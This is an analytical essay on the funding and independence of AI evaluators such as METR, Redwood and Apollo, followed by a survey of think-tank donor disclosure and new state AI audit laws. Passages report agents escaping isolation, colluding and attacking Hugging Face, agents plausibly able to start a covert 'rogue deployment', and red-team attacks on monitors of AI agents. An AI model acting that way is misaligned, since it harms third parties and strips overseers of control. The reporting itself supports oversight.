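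More often, companies grant only limited access. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, complained about how little time it had to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. METR thought this might have made its results less complete. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that evaluators across the field often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

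Auditors in older industries rely heavily on their clients' private records, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI companies rely on such information less. Companies have legitimate reasons to be cautious about sharing it. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

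### METR's donors and the $71 million

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that returned its FTX grant. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the team, which became a separate organisation in 2023. Its best-known work measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own.

METR names more than a dozen funders on its website. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme run from the conference organisation TED. Other funders include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, the British AI Security Institute, and Pew, which also paid for the nanotechnology project at the Wilson Center. The European Union's AI Office pays METR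 a small amount for technical advice.

On 14 August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. This was nearly five times what it had asked for the previous November, when METR (2025) told donors that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. Protos converted the new sum to $142 million a year, but that is a mistake unless METR can raise as much every six months and spend it as fast. Donors often spread commitments over several years.

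METR lists its funders without amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much it depends on any one donor. The list would look the same whether twenty donors gave similar sums or one gave $50 million of the $71 million.

METR's funding shows that philanthropy can support one well-known evaluator generously. That weakens the argument, made in a Tech Policy Press proposal, that AI companies should pay into a common assessment fund because philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support outside testing. Smaller groups may still struggle, but a common fund would make every evaluator that used it dependent on the industry.

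### Company money, staff donations and free tokens

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and takes no payment for its evaluations. It also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of the leading AI companies, a rule that its *Why donate?* repeats. The words "at the direction of" exclude money that Anthropic's staff could otherwise direct to METR through donor-advised funds. The rule cuts METR off from what may become the largest source of money for AI safety groups.

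METR's rule, as worded, does not cover former employees or outside investors. A former engineer who holds Anthropic shares would have the same interest in the share price as a current one, and an early investor might have a much larger interest.

METR does accept free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. These can be worth a lot. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues cite a test called ExploitBench, where evaluating several AI agents cost tens of thousands of dollars, either each or in total. Letting an evaluator run a company's model for free is like lending a car to a crash-test laboratory. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which makes them closer to a gift. METR could remove much of the doubt about its independence by publishing the list-price value of the tokens each company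 gives it.

### The conflict-of-interest policy

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Under its policy, staff should write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on an assessment, and what those people contributed. They should then ask whether a reasonable person with no ties to METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading this.

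The test is good because it does not rely on staff noticing their own bias, which biased people seldom do. Its weakness is that METR's own staff decide what a reasonable outsider would think. They know and like their colleagues, and may assume an outsider would be as relaxed about a former employer as they are.

The test also concerns the people who work on an assessment, while most of METR's critics worry about its donors. On donors, the policy says that METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders", but it gives no figure, such as a maximum share of income from one source.

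In a post on its security practices, METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation, including information about its funding and relationships with AI companies. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a company would not share unreleased work with an evaluator that talked freely about it. Secrecy about funding is harder to justify this way, although some donors may have asked for privacy.

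### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face inquiry

Redwood Research, another Californian non-profit, studies how to keep powerful AI systems under human control. It has reportedly received a grant of $36 million, about half of what METR raised in six months. Open Philanthropy had given it more than $20 million by 2023. The case for concern about Moskovitz and Tuna's influence over evaluators is therefore better documented for Redwood than for METR.

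Redwood also helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI, METR and Redwood all published reports on 26 August, according to Fortune. METR's *Brief independent investigation* found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

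These reports are only a moderate test of independence, because OpenAI had admitted the attack before they appeared. The investigators also had to work with records that OpenAI held. More troubling, OpenAI later fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The stated reason was improper sharing of information in an outside collaboration on safety.

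Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Donation records for METR or Redwood would not show this kind of pressure, because it falls on the employees who give evaluators information.

### Bass's chain from Anthropic to METR

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who would check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic wanted METR to have a central role. Two days later Kevin Bass accused METR on X of depending financially on Anthropic, the company it was supposed to check, and his post soon had nearly five million views. According to *稱找第三方評鑑機構衡量模型風險 X用戶：Anthropic自導自演AI末日論*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet udn, he argued that METR's backers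 would fall if Anthropic fell, and that METR was in effect on Anthropic's payroll.

Each step of the argument needs its own evidence.

| Step in Bass's argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna owned Anthropic shares | True. They moved them to a non-profit in 2025 |
| The shares fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving | Not established. Good Ventures' filing doesn't name Anthropic, and Coefficient's chief executive says the shares did not go to Coefficient |
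| Good Ventures or Coefficient pays METR | METR names neither as a funder, and Protos reported no direct grant from either |
| Anthropic pays METR | METR denies taking any money but accepts free tokens |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic are too kind | Mixed, with some severe criticism |

The charge against METR depends on the third step, which is weak but not quite disproved. METR's list ends with "many others", and a pooled fund such as Longview's can pass on money from donors whom the final recipient does not name. Coefficient's archive may not settle the matter either, because Protos found only $3.7 million there for the Tarbell Center, a small part of what other grant records show.

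Bass could have made a stronger case by citing other METR donors. METR names the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, and that fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, is an Anthropic investor. Another donor, Schmidt Sciences, spends the fortune that Eric Schmidt made at Google, which METR assesses and which has invested heavily in Anthropic. Jane Street bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024, so the individuals from the firm who gave to METR may have gained from them. METR acknowledges receiving money from all these donors, but without the amounts, outsiders can't tell whether it makes up a twentieth of METR's income or half.

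Personal ties are also easier to show than Coefficient's money. Ajeya Cotra, the former Open Philanthropy adviser, now works on METR's technical staff. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, an Argentine report, notes that METR also employs people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. The writer SE Gyges raised the same doubt in the title of an essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

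Barnes says METR must be independent to publish research that does not serve the companies' goals, and that it therefore accepts computing support from them but no money. This answers the claim that Anthropic pays METR, but not the critics' strongest point, which concerns donors who hold shares. Former employees present a dilemma, since few people who have never worked at a leading laboratory would know where to look for its failures.

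### What METR has published about the companies

METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reporting, which suggests that it isn't protecting the company. On 8 May 2026 it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the survey was little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before AI could do all of the research itself.

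METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning, but the risk may still have been low. Mowshowitz summarised a later METR review as questioning Anthropic's method while affirming that the risk was low. Such criticism makes it harder for a company to reassure regulators, because the reviewer it chose has called its argument inadequate, though a critic could see it as harmless to the company.

One objection to the survey drew on METR's own research. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. The developers expected the tools to save time and afterwards believed they had, but they took 19% longer when using them. That result suited neither the companies selling the tools nor the donors most worried about rapid progress, so it is hard to attribute to anyone's funding.

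Another way to check for favouritism is to compare METR's tests at Anthropic and OpenAI. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. METR published both results. The two exercises were not identical, and METR's summaries don't include how serious the flaws were, but there is no sign that METR held Anthropic to a softer standard.

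METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the risk report's finding that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. Under those terms, a company could not change the conclusion, but it could keep readers from seeing evidence that supported it.

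Anthropic gave METR about eleven weeks of access to internal data and let it interview staff. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's own help accounted for much of the change. It thought the past year's progress on standard tests matched that of the previous two years. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates and that METR's own team partly disagreed.

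That finding was awkward for Amodei, who, while the review was under way, had called on the industry to slow down. Investors may have welcomed it, because it described Anthropic as getting better at its work and appeared two weeks before the company's stock-market listing. It is therefore weaker evidence of independence than the review in May. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

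After METR's harsh review in May, Anthropic gave it more access in the autumn than any other outside group had. That counts against the fear that one harsh review will end a tester's relationship with a company, at least while the company has public reasons to look open.

The published reports are limited as a test because METR has mostly reviewed documents that companies chose to write, on subjects the companies chose, and because it relies on the companies' honesty. For its assessment of GPT-5, METR used OpenAI's answers to a checklist to increase its confidence in the results, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). After an October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. It had earlier described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots that should not be called audits.

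### The AI Evaluator Forum

In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. The forum said AI companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Its members have an interest in this recommendation, because they present themselves as independent and would be the obvious candidates for the work.

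Joe Bak-Coleman, lead author of the earlier article on industry influence in technology research, attacked the letter on 28 November. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that most of the forum's members belong to a single network, in which people who invested in AI companies fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs a newer group, Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and Longview.

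Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the intermediary were an oil investor's charity, and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". He also applies METR's reasonable-person test to the whole network. He expects defenders to reply that donors have given their shares away and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, because oversight works only if the public trusts it.

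The comparison is unfair to METR in one respect. He mentions a foundation that campaigned for a "smoke-free world" on money from Philip Morris, but METR refuses money from the AI companies. Oil investors also had little reason to pay for warnings that oil was dangerous, while METR's donors have paid for warnings about the dangers of AI. He doesn't show that a tie changed a finding, and he says his diagram of the connections is not exhaustive.

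These objections don't refute his point about shared outlook. Twelve evaluators with separate budgets may still agree on which dangers deserve testing, because the same few grantmakers chose them and they hire from the same few hundred people. He makes an exception for a few members of the forum, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a long-established civil liberties group. More members like it would help the forum more than another conflict-of-interest policy would.

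Outside commentators have these ties too. Bak-Coleman cites the Princeton-led paper by Chen and colleagues to support the claim that effective altruist money built much of the field. One of the paper's authors, Arvind Narayanan, is an Open Philanthropy grantee.

### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how the models are built.

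UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe the removals publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified. This is an important protection, because a company that removes an embarrassing fact by calling it model architecture can expect METR to object publicly.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access. At the lowest, groups such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Groups at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is at the top level. Anthropic decides each evaluator's level, so one that wants to move up has a reason to please it.

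Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. The agreement Anthropic announced in September was for eight weeks, so the company will soon be able to let it lapse.

The METR team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Banks get rotating teams of examiners. Anthropic has about 5,300 staff, or nearly 900 for each METR researcher. Krell still preferred the arrangement to nothing, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week.

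### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the agreements to its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary deal AI companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

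| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
| Length | Eight weeks, as announced in September | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 |
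| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports, with limits on the use of staff interviews | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, the company may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

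If an employee told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also limits what Apollo can publish about undocumented decisions, which an embedded evaluator is best placed to discover.

OpenAI agreed to let METR assess misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than evaluation. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire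 turned it down.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they broke Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot access OpenAI's internal chat system and can speak only to certain people. None of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. The three dismissed researchers agreed with him. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside assessors bargain for small improvements in access, and that he had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

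All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the terms support much of what they say. Around the same time, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents in which the company had lost control of its systems. The state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over documents, while METR can only negotiate. METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the scope of their next assessment.

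## How independence is protected and judged

METR negotiates its terms with each AI company, and most think tanks and campaign groups set their own funding rules. An institute can disclose its donors, turn some away or seek more. Its funders can give without conditions, or give enough that it never has to raise money again. These safeguards block different kinds of influence, and all have drawbacks.

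### Naming donors and amounts

A published donor list lets readers check for conflicts of interest themselves, and it is far more useful if it includes the amounts. Open Contracting Partnership's *Our finances* lists the funder, amount, dates and agreement for each grant, and shows which grants are restricted to a particular purpose. Any group with ordinary accounts could publish the same details.

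Many groups disclose much less. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a January 2025 study of 50 leading American think tanks, gives examples. The Council on Foreign Relations lists corporate members in three bands, the highest starting at $100,000, so readers can't tell a $100,000 gift from a $10 million one. The Brookings Institution names companies and governments but lets some foundations and individuals stay anonymous. In 2023, nine anonymous sources gave it just under $4 million.

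Disclosure tells readers about a tie but does not remove it, and a disclosed funder can still keep its own donors private. Transparify, which rates think tanks on financial openness, says it forced the pro-deregulation group EPICENTER to reveal that it was entirely funded and staffed by the Institute of Economic Affairs in London. The institute did not publish a list of its own donors.

The main drawback of disclosure is that some donors will give only in private. An article in Responsible Statecraft, Quincy's online magazine, acknowledges that American think tanks may also fear political retribution if they disclose their funding. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) accepts that groups under authoritarian governments can have good reason for secrecy, but argues that most North American groups do not.

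### How raters have scored openness

Transparify published its first ratings in 2014. Two raters separately searched each think tank's website, and a third person settled any disagreement. A think tank earned five stars if it listed every donor and showed how much each gave for which project, and no stars if it published nothing relevant. Directors saw their scores before publication and could object.

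In 2014 Transparify gave 35 of 169 think tanks four or five stars for transparency. Its last global report, *How has think tank transparency evolved in 2018?* (2018), counted nearly 100 transparent institutions, though the two lists may not have covered the same groups. Chr. Michelsen Institute's *Promoting transparency among nonprofit organizations* credits the ratings with persuading dozens of think tanks to publish their funders. That claim rests on Transparify's own data, which cover only think tanks it dealt with. But Transparify estimates that a think tank can usually improve its score in a few hours, so mild public embarrassment may well have been enough to persuade them.

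Quincy took up the work of rating think tanks' donor disclosure in 2025, using a five-star scale. A think tank gets one star for publishing a donor list, one for including no anonymous gifts of $10,000 or more, and one for updating the list every year. Giving exact amounts earns two more stars, while grouping donors into at least four bands by amount earns one. Eighteen of the 50 think tanks scored zero. The study's summary lists nine as fully transparent, while its main text gives ten as scoring four or five. By March 2026, according to Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), the tracker covered 75 foreign policy think tanks, about 40% of which named no donors.

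A group can get a high transparency score while depending entirely on one funder. The Berggruen Institute, which is funded by a single charitable trust, is among the top scorers. A think tank that has 200 donors and publishes exact figures would lose a star if one person gave $10,000 anonymously. Transparify's scale has the same limit, and Transparify says it examines neither where the money comes from nor what the think tanks write.

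Quincy's tracker adds up money only from foreign governments, the US government and large defence contractors. Quincy says it lacked the resources to cover more, and chose these because it campaigns against a militarised foreign policy. The tracker would therefore not show money from the foundations and individuals who support most AI risk groups. Quincy also proposes a federal law that would make non-profits that try to influence policy name company and government donors who give more than $10,000, but it would not cover Coefficient Giving or Jaan Tallinn either.

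Quincy also gives itself four stars, and discloses in a footnote that it employs the raters. Its claims about what the figures mean have become stronger. The 2025 study said that none of its data "implies any sort of causation", but the 2026 press release suggested that the findings might explain why so many think tanks backed the American war on Iran. Three of the groups Quincy criticised over the war publish no donors, so the tracker's data cannot be used to test that explanation for them.

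An article in *On Think Tanks* reports a survey in which 35% of the North American think tanks that replied disclosed their funding, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa. The article and the Quincy study share an author, so they are not fully independent assessments of American think tanks.

### Refusing some money

Refusing money from a type of donor removes the most obvious conflicts of interest. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Quincy that it had stopped taking money from the defence industry. But Heritage does not publish a list of its corporate donors, so outsiders have to take its word. RAND refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the US Department of Defense. But the department is RAND's main customer and provided most of the at least $1.4 billion that RAND received from the government between 2019 and 2023.

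The wording of these rules matters. Centre for Future Generations' *Our funding* says that the European think tank does not accept "primary funding" from governments or companies, so it could still accept smaller sums from them. METR and AI Now refuse money from AI companies altogether, but they could still accept foundation money that came from technology shares.

Refusing a donor's money can remove a conflict of interest but also leave an institute more dependent on its other donors. If four donors each give a quarter of the budget and the institute drops one on principle, each of the other three then supplies a third of a smaller budget, so losing any of them would do more harm.

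### Spreading income

An institute with many donors can risk offending one of them. A standard way to measure donor concentration is to square each donor's share of income and add the results. Competition regulators use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

Take an institute with an income of $10 million from four donors, who give $6 million, $1.5 million, $1.5 million and $1 million. Their shares are 60%, 15%, 15% and 10%:

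0.60² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.36 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.415

The result would be 1 with a single donor and 0.25 with four equal donors. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration. Here that number is about 2.4, so the institute's four donors protect its independence little better than two equal donors would.

Now suppose that the first two donors' wealth rests on shares in the same company. They will prosper and suffer together, so they count as one donor with 75%:

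0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.5625 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.595

That is equivalent to about 1.7 equal donors. If the share price halved and both donors halved their gifts, the institute would lose $3.75 million, compared with $3 million if only the largest donor held the shares.

Merging the two donors raises the index by 2 × 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.18. Treating them as one person is an extreme assumption, because they probably own other assets too. A reader who thinks their fortunes move together only about half as closely as merging implies could add half the increase, which gives 0.505.

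The grants listed for the Tarbell Center, the journalism charity, give an index of about 0.80 by the same method. Outsiders can't calculate METR's index because METR names its donors but not how much each gave.

The index measures how badly losing a donor would hurt a group, but it leaves out other things that affect independence. It doesn't include savings, which let Foresight run deficits for three years after its large gifts of 2013. It counts only money, so a company that gives none but controls access to its models does not appear. It also doesn't account for interests that donors share. The forty coatings manufacturers in the Larkfield example produce an index of 0.025, which looks excellent, but the index would be 1 if a reader judged that they should count as one donor because they all wanted the same answer.

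Finding more donors takes staff time, and each new one may want its own application and progress report. A small institute can spend so much effort on this that it would be freer to do its work with a single generous donor.

### Unrestricted and multi-year grants

An unrestricted grant pays for whatever the recipient decides to do, so the funder cannot choose the questions. The European AI & Society Fund, which makes grants to groups working on AI in the public interest, reports in *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* that such money let its grantees change strategy as politics shifted, though the Fund is assessing its own grants. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, writes that many think tanks in rich countries have long relied on unrestricted money, and that new funding problems now threaten their research.

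Even an unrestricted grant ends, and staff know it may not be renewed. The political scientists Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed dozens of current and former think tank staff and grant managers about research on nuclear weapons, and Quincy's 2025 study quotes some of them. One grant manager said that a recipient knows it "might not be funded next time around" if it is very disloyal. All 45 think tanks in Egeland and Pelopidas's sample took money from nuclear contractors or from governments with an interest in keeping the weapons, so they could not be compared with think tanks that took none. Still, the grant manager described the funder's side of the relationship, which researchers seldom hear about.

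Longer grants postpone a group's fear of losing its funding, and staggering them reduces it. If three funders each give $3 million over three years and the grants end in different years, only a third of the group's income is up for renewal at any time. The drawback is that a funder may have to keep paying for poor work with money that better groups could have used. Neither longer nor staggered grants affect which groups funders choose in the first place.

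### Endowments

An endowment is money that an institution invests to fund its work. The Nuffield Foundation, which the British car manufacturer Lord Nuffield set up in 1943, has an endowment and funds a group that works on AI. Its *Annual report and financial statements 2024* (2025) lists investments of £542 million and charitable spending of £28.4 million for the year, about 5% of its investments. No living donor can threaten to withdraw support, and according to the foundation's account of how it is run, the trustees choose their own successors.

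The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, studies how data and AI affect society and spent £3.2 million in 2024. Its *Our funders* page names Nuffield as its funder and acknowledges additional money from a few others. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuffield Foundation* records a grant of $500,000 over two years from 2023, and the Ford Foundation gave $250,000 for the two years to November 2026. Per year, these two grants together come to less than a tenth of what Ada spent in 2024.

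The endowment protects the Foundation's independence more than Ada's. Ada has its own governing board but is legally part of the Foundation, whose trustees have overall responsibility for it and could close it. Ada would score close to 1 on the concentration index. It differs from an institute with one rich patron because the Foundation has no company to defend and no new gifts to attract. Ada could still share the Foundation's outlook, as any grantee can share its funder's.

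The investments in Nuffield's endowment returned 9.5% in 2024, compared with 17.8% for their benchmark. About 3.5 percentage points of the gap came from private equity, which managers value on a different timetable. Part of the rest arose because Nuffield's managers thought it imprudent to invest too heavily in seven very large companies that dominated the American market. Those were presumably the big technology companies, several of which build AI. This caution may have reduced Nuffield's income, but it also left Ada's budget less dependent on the firms Ada studies.

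The greatest obstacle to endowing an institute is the size of the gift. At Nuffield's rate of spending, an institute with a budget of $10 million a year would need an endowment of about $190 million before it opened. Few donors will hand over that much and give up all control. An institute that can never run out of money can also continue for decades after its work stops being useful.

### Recusal rules

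Open Philanthropy published a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, which was still public in September 2025, shortly before the organization became Coefficient Giving. Staff who investigate grants must list, at least once a year, any family, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and sources of financial support that overlap with their work. The legal team decides how to handle each serious conflict. It may require the person to tell those who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or remove the person from the decision (recusal).

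Staff must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they cannot politely refuse, and they may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. The policy covers apparent as well as actual conflicts of interest. One of its examples is a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee.

This policy is stricter than what most think tanks publish, and it should stop the most obvious favouritism. Its largest gap is that it covers staff but does not mention the investments of the donors whose money they direct. An officer with $5,000 of Anthropic shares could face restrictions, while Moskovitz and Tuna's much larger stake falls outside the published rules. Outsiders also cannot see how often the legal team removed anyone, because the summary does not include a record of decisions.

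Recusal can mean losing expertise, because in a small field the person who knows an applicant best is often a friend or former colleague. The policy allows for the useful information such ties can provide, and the remedy depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. This is practical, but the rule may be weakest in fields where everybody knows everybody else.

### Outside review

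Independent reviewers can catch errors and exaggeration, but usually only after the important choices have been made. At the Nuffield Foundation, applicants send a short outline, and only those who meet the Foundation's criteria submit a full application for independent peer review. In 2024 the Foundation received 855 outlines and made 53 awards. Reviewers could improve the choice among full applications but had no say over which outlines were rejected before that stage. Review also takes months and relies on experts who may belong to the funder's circle.

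Donors sometimes review the work of the groups they fund. Leaked emails showed that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, let the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates, which was a donor, comment on a draft report about American policy towards Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes and kept her main argument. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, took $250,000 for a private study of whether the Emirates should join an agreement restricting exports of missiles and drones. Its chief executive sent the ambassador the proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. Institutes that let donors see drafts could publish the donors' comments, or at least name the commenters.

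### Public funding

Government funding frees an institute from depending on companies and rich individuals, but makes it depend on politicians. In March 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that 83% of programmes at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, were being cancelled. USAID had paid for policy research around the world. *On Think Tanks* reports that the Pakistan budget of Accountability Lab, a group that promotes open government, fell by about 60%. The National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds to support such groups abroad, sued the government over $167 million it said officials had wrongly withheld.

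The recipients had done nothing that would breach a conflict-of-interest policy. A multi-year budget set by statute, or an independent council that awarded the grants, would slow such a change but not prevent it.

### Financial audit and the new AI laws

Company accounts present a similar problem, because the company pays the firm that checks them. American law allows this but restricts the relationship between the two. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other work for it. After Enron collapsed the next year, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, now hires the auditor. The auditor may not keep the company's books, and the partner in charge must step aside after five years. A public board inspects auditors and can punish them.

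In 2026, two states began to write rules for AI audits. Illinois became the first state to require them (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). On 9 September, California's governor signed two bills. SB 813 creates state-approved "independent verification organizations" (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors (legislature's summary in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

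| | Listed companies' accounts | Illinois | California, SB 813 | California, AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company have an audit? | Yes | Yes, every year from 2028, for large developers of advanced models | No | No |
| Who may do it | Accounting firms registered with the public board | Auditors with proven competence in the safety of advanced models | Organisations the state has approved, under criteria due by 2028 | Auditors on a state register, from 2029 |
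| Who pays | The company | The developer | The company, at market rates | No rule in the summary |
| Barred ties | Shares in the client, fees that depend on the result, several kinds of consulting | A financial interest of either party in the other, pay that depends on the result | Pay that depends on the result, operational or management dependence | Seeking or taking a job with the client during the audit, any interest likely to impair objectivity |

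The Illinois act gives auditors more access than most evaluators have been able to negotiate. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The public will see less, since the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, though the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterwards (DLA Piper, 2026).

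Illinois forbids auditors' pay from depending on the audit's result, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains, but the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year. The market for these audits will probably be small. International ethics rules for accountants require extra safeguards when one listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. An auditor that worked only for six AI developers, each paying the same, would get nearly 17% of its fees from each.

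A second gap concerns auditors' donors. The Illinois rule covers the financial interests that the developer and the auditor have in each other. If a non-profit auditor's main donor owned shares in the developer, neither party would have the kind of interest the law firms describe. California's AB 1405 is worded more broadly and could cover such a donor if officials decide that the tie would impair the auditor's objectivity. SB 813 requires approved organisations to report each year any funding changes that bear on their independence.

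California also weakened a proposed limit on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version, according to the summary, bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

Business groups objected that the effort was premature. According to the meeting-summary site Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that there were no objective standards yet for judging AI auditors, and that a register without them would "breed distrust". She was right that the standards are immature, and SB 813 requires a state agency to consult on them and set criteria by 2028. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and nobody has to use the approved organisations. However,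 if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit that met the standards as relevant evidence.

### Checks for a reader holding a report

Most readers of a report on AI or nanomaterials cannot repeat the research, but they can find out how much of it they must take on trust. The checks below start with those that take a few minutes.

1. Find out who paid. Look in the acknowledgements, on the publisher's website and in the tax returns of private foundations. Think tank witnesses before committees of the House of Representatives are supposed to file a disclosure form, though many ignore the rule. If no funder appears anywhere, the stake is unknown, which is a reason to rely more on the later checks.

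2. Work out what the funder gains or loses from the conclusion. A company's stake is usually plain. For an individual or foundation, look for shareholdings and for causes the donor has supported for years.

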